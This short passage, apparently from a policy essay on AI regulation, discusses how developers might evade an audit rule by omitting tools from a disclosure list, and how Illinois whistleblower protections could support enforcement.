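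A developer could still cheat by leaving a tool off the list. An assessor might notice, perhaps by picking some of the training data and asking what produced it, but the engineers who use the tool are more likely to know, so the rule would work best alongside legal protection for employees who report omissions. Illinois's whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before its audits begin.
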